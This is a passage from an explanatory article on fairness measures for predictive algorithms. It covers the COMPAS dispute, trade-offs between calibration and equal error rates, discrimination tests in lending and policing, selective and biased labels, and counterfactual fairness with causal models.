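ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion after its own analysis of the data, and argued for comparing predictive values, meaning how often higher-risk and lower-risk labels proved correct. The *Technical Response to Northpointe* acknowledged that one of ProPublica's statistical models was less accurate, but attributed this to including people with less than two years of follow-up, which that type of model can handle.

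Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 Black and white defendants in the same data supports both sides' observations. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity at the relevant cut-offs, but its error rates differed by race at every cut-off. A significant gap remained at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low.

The base rates explain much of this. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Putting these figures and ProPublica's error rates into the identity gives similar precision for the two groups, about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The gap was larger for lower-risk labels, which were correct for about 65% of the Black defendants and 72% of the white defendants who received them.

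If COMPAS had instead identified 60% of reoffenders with 60% precision in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Northpointe could not have removed this gap while keeping predictive parity and equal true positive rates.

The gap in error rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a policy in which defendants labelled higher-risk receive the maximum penalty and all others receive the minimum. If the maximum were one year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about eleven weeks longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the label instead brought extra support, the same error rates would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend received that support more often than their white counterparts.

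The theorems show that no tool could fully meet both sides' demands on these data. They don't determine which measure a court should prefer or how large a gap it should accept. They also take the recorded outcomes as given, although an arrest is an imperfect record of a crime. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in ProPublica's two-year data sets. Chouldechova prepared her data in the same way, so the base rates and precision figures above are less certain than they look.

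### The case for equal error rates

Supporters of equal opportunity argue from the applicant's point of view. Someone who would repay has done nothing to deserve a lower chance of a loan, and a high repayment rate among other borrowers does not help that person. Hardt and colleagues add that a perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity, but violates equal selection rates if base rates differ. Equal selection rates can also hide careless treatment. A lender could choose good applicants from one group and pick at random from the other, and still approve the same share of each.

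Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to collect better data. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to predict well for a small group, and creditworthy members of that group are then refused loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve enough of them anyway and pay for the extra defaults.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated how much profit a lender would lose under each measure, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. In the simulation, the lender broke even on people with an 82% chance of avoiding serious arrears on any account. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the lender had to predict as poorly for every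 group as for the one that was hardest to predict. The lender also had to decide at random on applicants whose scores fell between two cut-offs.

All the rules except the single cut-off set different cut-offs by race, which would raise a disparate treatment problem under US lending law. The profit figures also depend on the model's accuracy, and equal opportunity would cost less with better predictions.

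### Why error rates are hard to interpret

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that differences in error rates often reflect how risk is spread within each group, not how the decision-maker treats people. The hypothetical lender's figures fit this explanation. Suppose every approved applicant had a 90% chance of repaying, while rejected applicants had a 40% chance in group A and 30% in group B. A single cut-off of 65%, applied to accurate scores, would produce the decisions in the example. The true positive rates would differ only because 800 people in group A and 500 in group B were above the cut-off.

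Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A lender that holds one group to a stricter standard does so at the margin, where applicants only just pass or fail. Error rates average over everyone, including people nowhere near the cut-off, so they can change when the lender's behaviour doesn't. If another 440 people from group A applied with no prospect of repaying, and the lender rejected them all without changing any other decision, group A's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 12.5%, the same as group B's.

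A system can also equalise false positive rates by becoming less accurate for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Broward County data and measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then made the scores of Black defendants less precise by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. False positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57.

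They recommend instead that the decision-maker estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everyone. If mistakes are equally harmful for everybody, this produces the best decision for each person given the available information. They accept that differences in harm, limited funds or effects on other people could justify different cut-offs.

The argument also depends on how much the lender knows about each group. Suppose it had poorer data on group B and could sort the applicants only into 500 with a 70% chance of repaying and 500 with a 50% chance. With the same 65% cut-off, it would approve 350 of the 600 repayers instead of 450, so the true positive rate would fall from 75% to 58%. The scores would still be calibrated and the cut-off the same for everyone, but creditworthy people would lose loans because the lender knew too little about them, which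 is the harm that supporters of equal opportunity want to expose.

An error-rate gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. Hardt and colleagues proved this limitation for their own measures. They built one case in which the best score used group membership or a close substitute for it, and another in which the best score used only a direct predictor such as income. The joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes was identical in both cases, so any test that uses only those three things must give the same result for both.

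### What calibration can find and miss

The main argument for calibration is that a score should indicate the same risk in every group. If a score of 7 indicates higher risk for men than for women, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat men and women with that score differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel found this problem in the Broward County data, where fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. The scores did not take sex into account, so a court that used one cut-off could detain lower-risk women while releasing higher-risk men.

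But calibration doesn't require a score to use all the relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this weakness to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. Suppose everyone in group A lives in one district and everyone in group B in another, and the hypothetical lender scores people only by district. It gives group A a score of 80% and group B 60%, which are the groups' repayment rates, so both scores are calibrated. With a cut-off of 65%, the lender approves all of group A, including 200 people with only a 40% chance of repaying, and rejects all of group B, including the 500 people with a 90% chance.

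An auditor who checked only calibration would pass this lender. Comparing true positive rates would reveal the disparity, because the rate would be 100% for one group and zero for the other. The auditor could also check whether the lender had ignored available information that would have improved its predictions.

### How close a system can get

Exact equality may be unnecessary, and the conflict is mild when base rates are similar. If precision and true positive rates are 90% in both groups, base rates of 62% and 60% imply false positive rates of about 16% and 15%, while base rates of 80% and 60% imply 40% and 15%. Very accurate predictions also reduce the gap. Raising precision to 99% in the second case would lower the false positive rates to about 3.6% and 1.4%.

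Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version of this, showing that a system can come close to satisfying all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect.

A lender could still satisfy both predictive parity and equal opportunity, because the identity allows precision and true positive rates to match across groups if false positive rates differ. But this may be unattractive with the available data. To raise group B's true positive rate to 90%, the hypothetical lender would need to approve 90 more repayers. If it can't tell which of the rejected applicants with a 30% chance of repaying will repay, it would have to approve about 300 of them, and about 210 would default. Precision in group B would fall to 67.5%.

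The lender could instead reject about 133 more people from group A at random. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 75% and precision of 90%. But 120 people who would have repaid would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain one.

### Testing for equality in credit data

Small samples produce differences in error rates by chance, as they do in selection rates. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, use a chi-squared test that works for all three families. To test equalized odds, the auditor separates applicants who would repay from those who would default. Within each set, the auditor compares the number of approvals each group received with the number it would have received if all groups had the same approval rate.

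The hypothetical lender approved 1,170 of 1,400 repayers. If it had approved repayers in both groups at the same rate, group A would have had about 669 approvals and group B 501, but the actual figures were 720 and 450. To test for equalized odds, the auditor squares each difference between an actual and an expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results for approvals and rejections. This gives about 56 for repayers and 59 for defaulters, or 116 in total. If equalized odds held, the total would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. The same test for predictive parity gives a total of zero.

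Hurlin and colleagues applied the test to a German data set of 1,000 loans, 310 of them to women. About 35% of the women and 28% of the men had defaulted. When they included gender as an input, they rejected equality for most combinations of six models and six measures. After they removed gender, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant. But a neural network still failed the tests of equal selection rates, with p-values around 0.01.

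Small changes in training also affected the results. The researchers trained a second decision tree after changing the range of settings, such as how many layers the tree could have. The original tree had passed, but the new one failed on almost every measure. A lender could have used either, so an audit of one version may reveal little about the next.

Several models passed tests from all three families, even though the base rates differed. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern true rates, because a sample can be too small to reveal a difference in those rates. Only 109 women and 191 men had defaulted. If a model approved about half of them, the gap in false positive rates would need to be around 17 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers also tested the models on the loans they had used for training, so the results may not hold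 for new applicants.

### Choosing a measure

Chhun and colleagues suggest that financial firms first check whether the law requires equal selection rates. In their analysis, French and European law does not appear to require this in finance. They also advise against equal selection rates when the groups' risks differ substantially, because the firm might have to approve many people who would default.

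The choice between separation and sufficiency depends partly on why the groups differ. If the differences reflect risks that the firm legitimately wants to consider, Chhun and colleagues lean towards sufficiency. If they mainly reflect past bias or structural inequality, separation may be better, because sufficiency would carry those differences into new decisions. People may disagree about why the groups differ, and the loan records alone won't settle the question.

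The firm should also decide which mistake it most wants to avoid. Sufficiency suits a lender that worries most about granting loans people can't repay, while separation suits one that worries most about refusing people who would have repaid. Hurlin and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Kozodoi and colleagues that recommended separation for credit scoring because it accounts for the different costs of the two mistakes.

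If the hypothetical lender prioritised reliable approvals, it would favour predictive parity, which it already meets. If it prioritised access for creditworthy applicants, it would favour equal opportunity and have to deal with a 15-percentage-point gap. Chhun and colleagues find no universal threshold for an acceptable gap on any of these measures. They advise firms to consider the gap's size, statistical uncertainty and practical effects, and to document the trade-offs. They also want senior management to help make the choice instead of leaving it to data scientists.

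## When the recorded outcome is missing or wrong

The hypothetical lender's error rates depend on outcomes that a real lender wouldn't have for rejected applicants. A recorded outcome may also be wrong or measure the wrong thing.

### Outcomes that exist only for approved applicants

Lenders see outcomes only for the people they approve, employers see the work only of people they hire, and hospitals get test results only for patients whom doctors send for testing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in child welfare, policing and financial auditing.

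Missing outcomes don't affect selection rates, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, but they can badly distort error rates. If an auditor left out rejected applicants, the hypothetical lender's true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, because every repayer still in the data got a loan. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that evaluating a model only on approved applicants can be highly misleading, particularly for fairness measures.

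Lenders use reject inference to compensate for the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants. One method is to train a model on approved applicants and use it to predict how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Another is to give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. Both usually assume that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded data would repay at the same rate. This assumption fails if, for example, loan officers rejected people because of something they noticed in an interview but didn't record.

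Errors in these predictions carry over to the audit. In group B, 30% of rejected applicants would have repaid. If reject inference put the figure at 60%, the estimated true positive rate would be 60% (450 of 750) instead of 75%, and the gap with group A would double from 15 to 30 percentage points.

The lender may also have no approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012. About 46% came from people with credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan. Any prediction for this group has to extrapolate from people with better scores.

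Some statistical methods allow approval to depend on information missing from the records, but they need a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but is unrelated to approval once repayment and the other recorded data are accounted for. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Bücker argues that this was inevitable because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps.

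The success of reject inference is also hard to measure because the true outcomes of rejected applicants remain unknown. Simulations avoid this problem. In the simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), models trained only on approved applicants performed worse than models trained on all applicants, and reject inference recovered some of the loss. But approval in that simulation depended only on recorded data, which makes reject inference easier.

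### Bounds and random approvals

An auditor can instead calculate the highest and lowest true positive rates that the missing outcomes allow. In group A, anywhere from none to all of the 200 rejected applicants might have repaid, so the rate is between 78% (720 of 920) and 100%. The range is wider for group B because the lender rejected more people.

| Share of rejected applicants who would repay | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B |
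|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 78% to 100% | 47% to 100% |
| 20% to 50% | 88% to 95% | 64% to 82% |
| Actual shares (40% and 30%) | 90% | 75% |

Without assumptions, the auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate. If the auditor can justify the narrower range in the second row, group A's rate must be higher, by between 6 and 30 percentage points. LendingClub granted loans to only 14% of applicants in 2012. Of the 53,367 borrowers, 8,644 defaulted. From these counts alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%.

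The lender can narrow the range by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it lent to 50 of the 500 rejected applicants in group B and 15 repaid, the estimated true positive rate would be 75%, with a confidence interval of about 68% to 84%. The lender would bear the losses on the other 35 loans.

If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. The most lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained, so an auditor can observe those people's outcomes. The auditor can then extend the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if everyone were released. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the assignment of bail judges to correct for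 unseen outcomes. This method doesn't work for a lender that applies the same model and cut-off to every application.

### Why average default rates can mislead

Gary Becker's outcome test needs outcomes only for people who got a loan. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, it approves only that group's safest applicants, so the group's borrowers should default less often. A lower default rate in one group would then suggest discrimination against it.

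But average default rates also depend on how risk varies among borrowers. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 20%. In one group, half the borrowers have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, so 10% default. In another, one tenth have a 5% risk and nine tenths have a 15% risk, so 14% default. Under the outcome test, the lender would appear stricter with the first group, although it used the same cut-off for both. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects error rates.

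Equal default rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose the lender kept the 20% limit for the first group but rejected anyone in the second group with a risk above 12%. If everyone it approved in the second group had a 10% risk, both groups would default at 10%, even though the lender was rejecting people in the second group whom it would have approved had they been in the first.

### Looking at marginal applicants

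A better comparison uses marginal applicants, the ones who only just got a loan. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applications to two loan officers, one stricter than the other, and each officer handles 1,000 applications from each group.

| | Stricter officer | More lenient officer | Extra loans | Extra loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 650 of 700 repay | 700 of 800 repay | 100 | 50 (50%) |
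| Group B | 370 of 400 repay | 445 of 500 repay | 100 | 75 (75%) |

The more lenient officer's borrowers repay at similar rates on average, 87.5% in group A and 89% in group B. But the marginal borrowers are much more likely to repay in group B, which suggests that the bank holds that group to a higher standard. The calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the stricter officer approved. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, call this approach statistically compelling but note that it requires nearly random assignment and records of each decision-maker's actions.

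### The threshold test

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a threshold test to estimate police officers' standards for searching drivers. They assume that officers judge how likely a stopped driver is to have contraband, and search if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold can differ by the driver's race and by police department. A lower threshold means that officers search on weaker evidence.

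The researchers could observe only how often officers searched each group and how often those searches found contraband. The test estimates which thresholds and distributions of risk would produce those rates. Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the threshold, the average risk and the spread of risk) but only two observed rates, so different values of the unknowns can fit equally well. To narrow them down, the researchers assumed that a group's risk in a department combines a race effect shared by all departments with a department effect shared by all races. For four racial groups and 100 departments, this assumption reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates.

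They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The threshold and outcome tests differed most clearly in Raleigh, where officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. Under the outcome test, this would suggest discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test gave the opposite result, with thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that some Black drivers were easy to identify as high-risk, perhaps because contraband was in plain view, and that this raised the average success rate.

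The gap between thresholds persisted when the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard. When they replaced race with the day of the week, they found little difference between thresholds, as expected. But they couldn't rule out that officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers. Gaebler and Goel add that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model, because the data alone don't determine the thresholds.

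### Combining approval and repayment rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test, which finds discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among its borrowers. They prove that a finding of discrimination is correct if one group's share of the people with a given chance of repaying steadily rises or steadily falls as that chance increases. This condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing.

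For police searches, the equivalent warning sign is that officers search a group more often but find contraband less often. In data on 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies, the combined test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than they required for Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research.

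For the hypothetical lender, the combined test is inconclusive because group B has fewer approvals but the same repayment rate. The test can also be wrong if one group's risk is much easier to judge. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies the same cut-off to both groups. It approves 38% of the first group, whose borrowers repay at a rate of 67%, and 50% of the second, whose borrowers repay at a rate of 62%. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the first group.

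All these tests also need accurate outcome data. Suppose the hypothetical lender's payment system wrongly recorded 45 of group B's 450 repayers as defaulters. Group B's repayment rate would appear to be 81% instead of 90%, and an outcome test would suggest that the lender had been too generous to group B.

### When health costs stand in for health needs

A label can be accurately recorded and still measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software, which did not use race as an input, predicted patients' care costs for the following year.

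The researchers had scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

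An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found little wrong. Among the top 5% of patients by predicted risk, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers to care such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and possible discrimination by doctors. Because the health system spent less on equally ill Black patients, accurate cost predictions understated their needs.

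To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three models the same way, each on a different outcome, and compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
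| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The researchers also simulated enrolment in a programme that, like the real one, took 1.3% of the sample. Black patients would make up 17.2% of those enrolled if the programme chose by predicted cost, and 29.2% if it chose by predicted health. In the real programme they made up 19.2%, so doctors' judgement had corrected only a small part of the problem.

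The paper also reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme. That figure comes from a different simulation, which replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally ill. It estimates the effect of closing the health gap completely, not of switching labels.

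The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The original gap may have been larger, because counts of chronic conditions rely on diagnoses and so miss illness in people who have trouble seeing a doctor.

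### Arrests, performance reviews and past decisions

Arrest records have a similar weakness. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest half the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 20% and 10%, and a score that correctly gave both groups the same risk would look badly calibrated. The COMPAS analyses have this problem because they count someone who reoffended without being caught as a non-reoffender.

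In hiring, employers may use performance reviews as a label for success in the job. If supervisors underrate one group, a model trained on their reviews will learn to do the same, and its predictions will look accurate in an audit that uses those reviews. Using past selection decisions as the label carries the same risk. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of St George's Medical School, whose admissions algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities because it was based on earlier decisions. Pymetrics' models used current employees as examples of success, so they too could reflect an employer's past hiring decisions.

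*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of wrongly recorded outcomes by changing some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. This affected measured fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

### What an auditor can check without a better label

The auditor can first ask what the organisation wants to know and how the recorded outcome could differ from that for each group. If several imperfect labels are available, comparing them may reveal a problem, as it did with health costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the AEquity method could identify the least biased of the three health labels using data from only 1,024 patients.

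Coston's method tests whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than something it shouldn't be predicting, such as race. A model trained to predict law students' first-year grades failed this test because its AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, was 0.63 for those grades but 0.89 for whether a student was white. Of two versions trained to conceal race or sex, the one meant to conceal race also failed the race test.

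The AUC figures are more convincing than the formal test, which compares the size of the prediction errors. Because 93% of the students were white, a model with no information about individuals could predict race with a small error for most of them by assigning everyone a 93% chance of being white. That approach doesn't work for predicting whether someone's grades are above the median. Coston recalibrates the predictions for each outcome, but this doesn't remove the advantage.

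For COMPAS, the AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, and the formal test was inconclusive for both age and race. Even a clear pass would not have validated re-arrest as a measure of crime, because a model can predict arrests better than it predicts race even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

Other methods look for signs of label errors in the data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) compares human annotations of images with a model's predictions, and treats more frequent disagreement in one group as a sign of possible label errors. But a model that has learned the annotators' systematic errors will repeat them, so the comparison can miss them. *KAISEN* (2026) presents a diagnostic meant to distinguish label errors from disparities caused by a clinical model. In 48 trials where the model caused the disparity, the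 researchers deliberately gave the diagnostic the wrong input columns. It missed the real cause every time, attributing the disparity to the labels in 12 trials and finding no material disparity in the other 36.

An auditor can also calculate how many errors would overturn a finding. In the example with the faulty payment system, group B has 95 recorded defaults, and the gap with group A would disappear if 45 of them were wrong. The auditor could check a random sample of the 95 files to judge whether that many errors are plausible.

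In larger audits, auditors may be able to measure the outcome carefully for a random sample and use a model to estimate it for everyone else. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a method that corrects for errors in the model's estimates. In two medical audits, the method roughly halved the variance of the results compared with using the random sample alone, which is about the gain from doubling the size of that sample.

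## Counterfactual fairness: changing the group in a causal model

The tests so far compare groups. An auditor can also take one rejected applicant and check whether that person would have got the loan as a member of the other group. The simplest way is attribute flipping, where the auditor changes only the entry in the group column and runs the model again.

Attribute flipping detects only direct use of the group column, so it can't change any decision by the hypothetical lender, whose model doesn't use group. If belonging to group B has lowered an applicant's income, the flipped application still contains the lower income.

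To test for counterfactual fairness, the auditor changes the group and also everything that group membership affected. This requires a causal model.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a graph of a lender's decisions, one arrow might run from group to income and another from income to the decision. A variable is downstream of group if you can reach it from group by following the arrows.

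The graph shows which variables affect which others, but not by how much. To specify this, the auditor writes a structural equation for each variable. The equation calculates the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors, such as talent or luck, that nothing in the graph affects. The graph and equations together form a structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

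Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used these models to define their criterion. In the notation of the earlier sections, with G for a person's group and X for the other recorded data, a decision is counterfactually fair if, for every other group g′:

Pr(D(g) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = Pr(D(g′) = 1 | X = x, G = g)

D(g) is the decision the person gets in their actual group, g, and D(g′) is the decision they would get in group g′. Both sides of the equation describe the same person. Comparing two people from different groups who have the same income would be a different test, because the person from the disadvantaged group may have overcome more to earn it.

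The calculation has three steps. The auditor infers the person's background factors from their data (abduction), changes the person's group (action), and recalculates every variable that depends on it, keeping the background factors the same (prediction).

### A ten-point advantage

Suppose an employer selects everyone who scores at least 65 on a test, and group A has an advantage of 10 points:

score = ability + 10 × G

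Here G is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. An applicant from group B scores 60 and the employer rejects her.

1. Abduction: she got no bonus, so her ability is 60.
2. Action: the auditor changes G from 0 to 1.
3. Prediction: her score becomes 60 + 10, or 70, which is above the cut-off.

The decision changes, so it is not counterfactually fair to her. An applicant from group B who scored 50 would have scored 60 in group A and still failed. The advantage changes the result only for people in group B who scored at least 55 but less than 65, and for people in group A who scored at least 65 but less than 75.

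The employer could remove the effect with cut-offs of 65 for group A and 55 for group B, which would select everyone with an ability of at least 55. Attribute flipping would misjudge both rules. It would pass the single cut-off because that rule doesn't use group, and flag the separate cut-offs because an applicant from group B with a score of 60 would fail if the auditor changed her group but not her score. Separate cut-offs would also raise a disparate treatment problem under US law.

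Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge drivers of that race. If the insurer also includes race, a linear model can separate the two reasons for choosing a red car, letting the insurer charge only for aggression.

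### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on real data from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, using college grades and entrance exam scores to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex affected all three, so using any recorded variable without adjustment could make the predictions unfair.

The researchers built two models meant to be counterfactually fair. For the first, they assumed that an unseen factor, knowledge, affected all the grades and scores, and they inferred each student's knowledge after allowing for race and sex. For the second, they predicted college grades and exam scores from race and sex, and used only the differences between each student's actual results and the predictions. They compared both with two ordinary models.

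| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Grades, exam scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and exam scores only | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Differences from predicted grades and scores | 0.918 |

The fair models were less accurate, with root mean squared errors 5% to 6% higher than that of the model that used every input. But the researchers thought the first-year grades were biased, so the fair models may have lost accuracy partly because they reproduced less of that bias.

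They then simulated the same students with a different race or sex. The simulation assumes that the knowledge model is true, so it can't test that model. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, though less for the one that didn't use race. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the knowledge model.

### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

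Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of group on the decision, including effects that many people would accept. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). This gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and it disappeared within departments.

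In a causal graph of Berkeley's admissions, sex can affect admission directly or through choice of department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that if sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables, counterfactual fairness requires equal admission rates for men and women. Berkeley would therefore have failed this criterion even if every department had treated men and women identically.

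Path-specific fairness lets the auditor forbid only some of the routes by which group affects the result. The auditor changes the person's group along the forbidden routes and keeps their actual group along the others. Suppose that six points of group A's ten-point advantage come from better teaching, which gave its members skills the job requires, and four come from questions that favour their cultural background. The result for the applicant from group B who scored 60 then depends on which of these routes the auditor forbids.

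| Forbidden routes | Counterfactual score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Culturally biased questions | 64 | Rejected |
| Better teaching | 66 | Selected |
| Both | 70 | Selected |

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) presents a prediction method that meets this standard. The method removes effects along forbidden causal paths but keeps all other information in the data about the individual. In the example, an employer that objected only to the questions would subtract four points from the score of everyone in group A and leave the rest unchanged.

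Someone has to decide which routes are acceptable, because the data can't settle it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) treats this as an advantage, because drawing the graph makes the value judgement explicit. At Berkeley, an auditor might accept the route through department as the applicants' own choice. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of the problem that anti-discrimination law exists to address. At Duke Power, the route through department was unacceptable because the company had imposed it. A regulator or court may therefore need to judge the routes, especially if the organisation under audit would benefit from having more of them accepted.

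### Different models that fit the same data

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments. Suppose scores on the employer's test follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 and an average of 70 in group A and 60 in group B. The model with the ten-point bonus fits these figures, but so does a model in which different background factors matter in each group, so that a person who would do well in one group might do poorly in the other.

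The table gives the chance that a rejected applicant from group B would have passed as a member of group A. This chance depends on how closely the score a person would get in group A is correlated with the score they would get in group B.

| Correlation between the two scores | Applicant who scored 60 | Applicant who scored 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ten-point bonus) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 50% |
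| 0 | 69% | 69% |

Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so no data can show the correlation between a person's scores in the two groups. Silva (2024), who helped devise counterfactual fairness, makes this point about the general case in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

The arrows may be uncertain too. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, used an algorithm to search resampled data for plausible graphs and repeated the audit with each one. In a simulation with two inputs, they measured how many negative decisions would become positive if the person's group changed. For one of their classifiers:

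| Assumption about the graph | Decisions that change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 68% |
| Neither input affects group | 59.5% | 50% to 71% |
| Group doesn't affect the first input | 0.3% | 0% to 5% |

The two narrow intervals don't overlap, so at least one is wrong. A narrow interval means that the plausible graphs give similar results under the chosen assumption, which may be false.

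Valério and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the Broward County data without using race. They assumed that nothing else in the data affected race, age or sex. Changing a defendant's race from white to Black turned 27% to 42% of the predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, depending on the classifier.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, examined the COMPAS scores themselves and allowed for hidden causes. They separated direct effects of race, indirect effects through variables such as criminal record, and "spurious" effects, which come from a shared cause of race and the score. For each effect, their method calculates a range of values that fit the data and the plausible causal graphs. They found a spurious effect that raised Black defendants' scores. Birthplace could be such a shared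 cause, since segregation links it to race.

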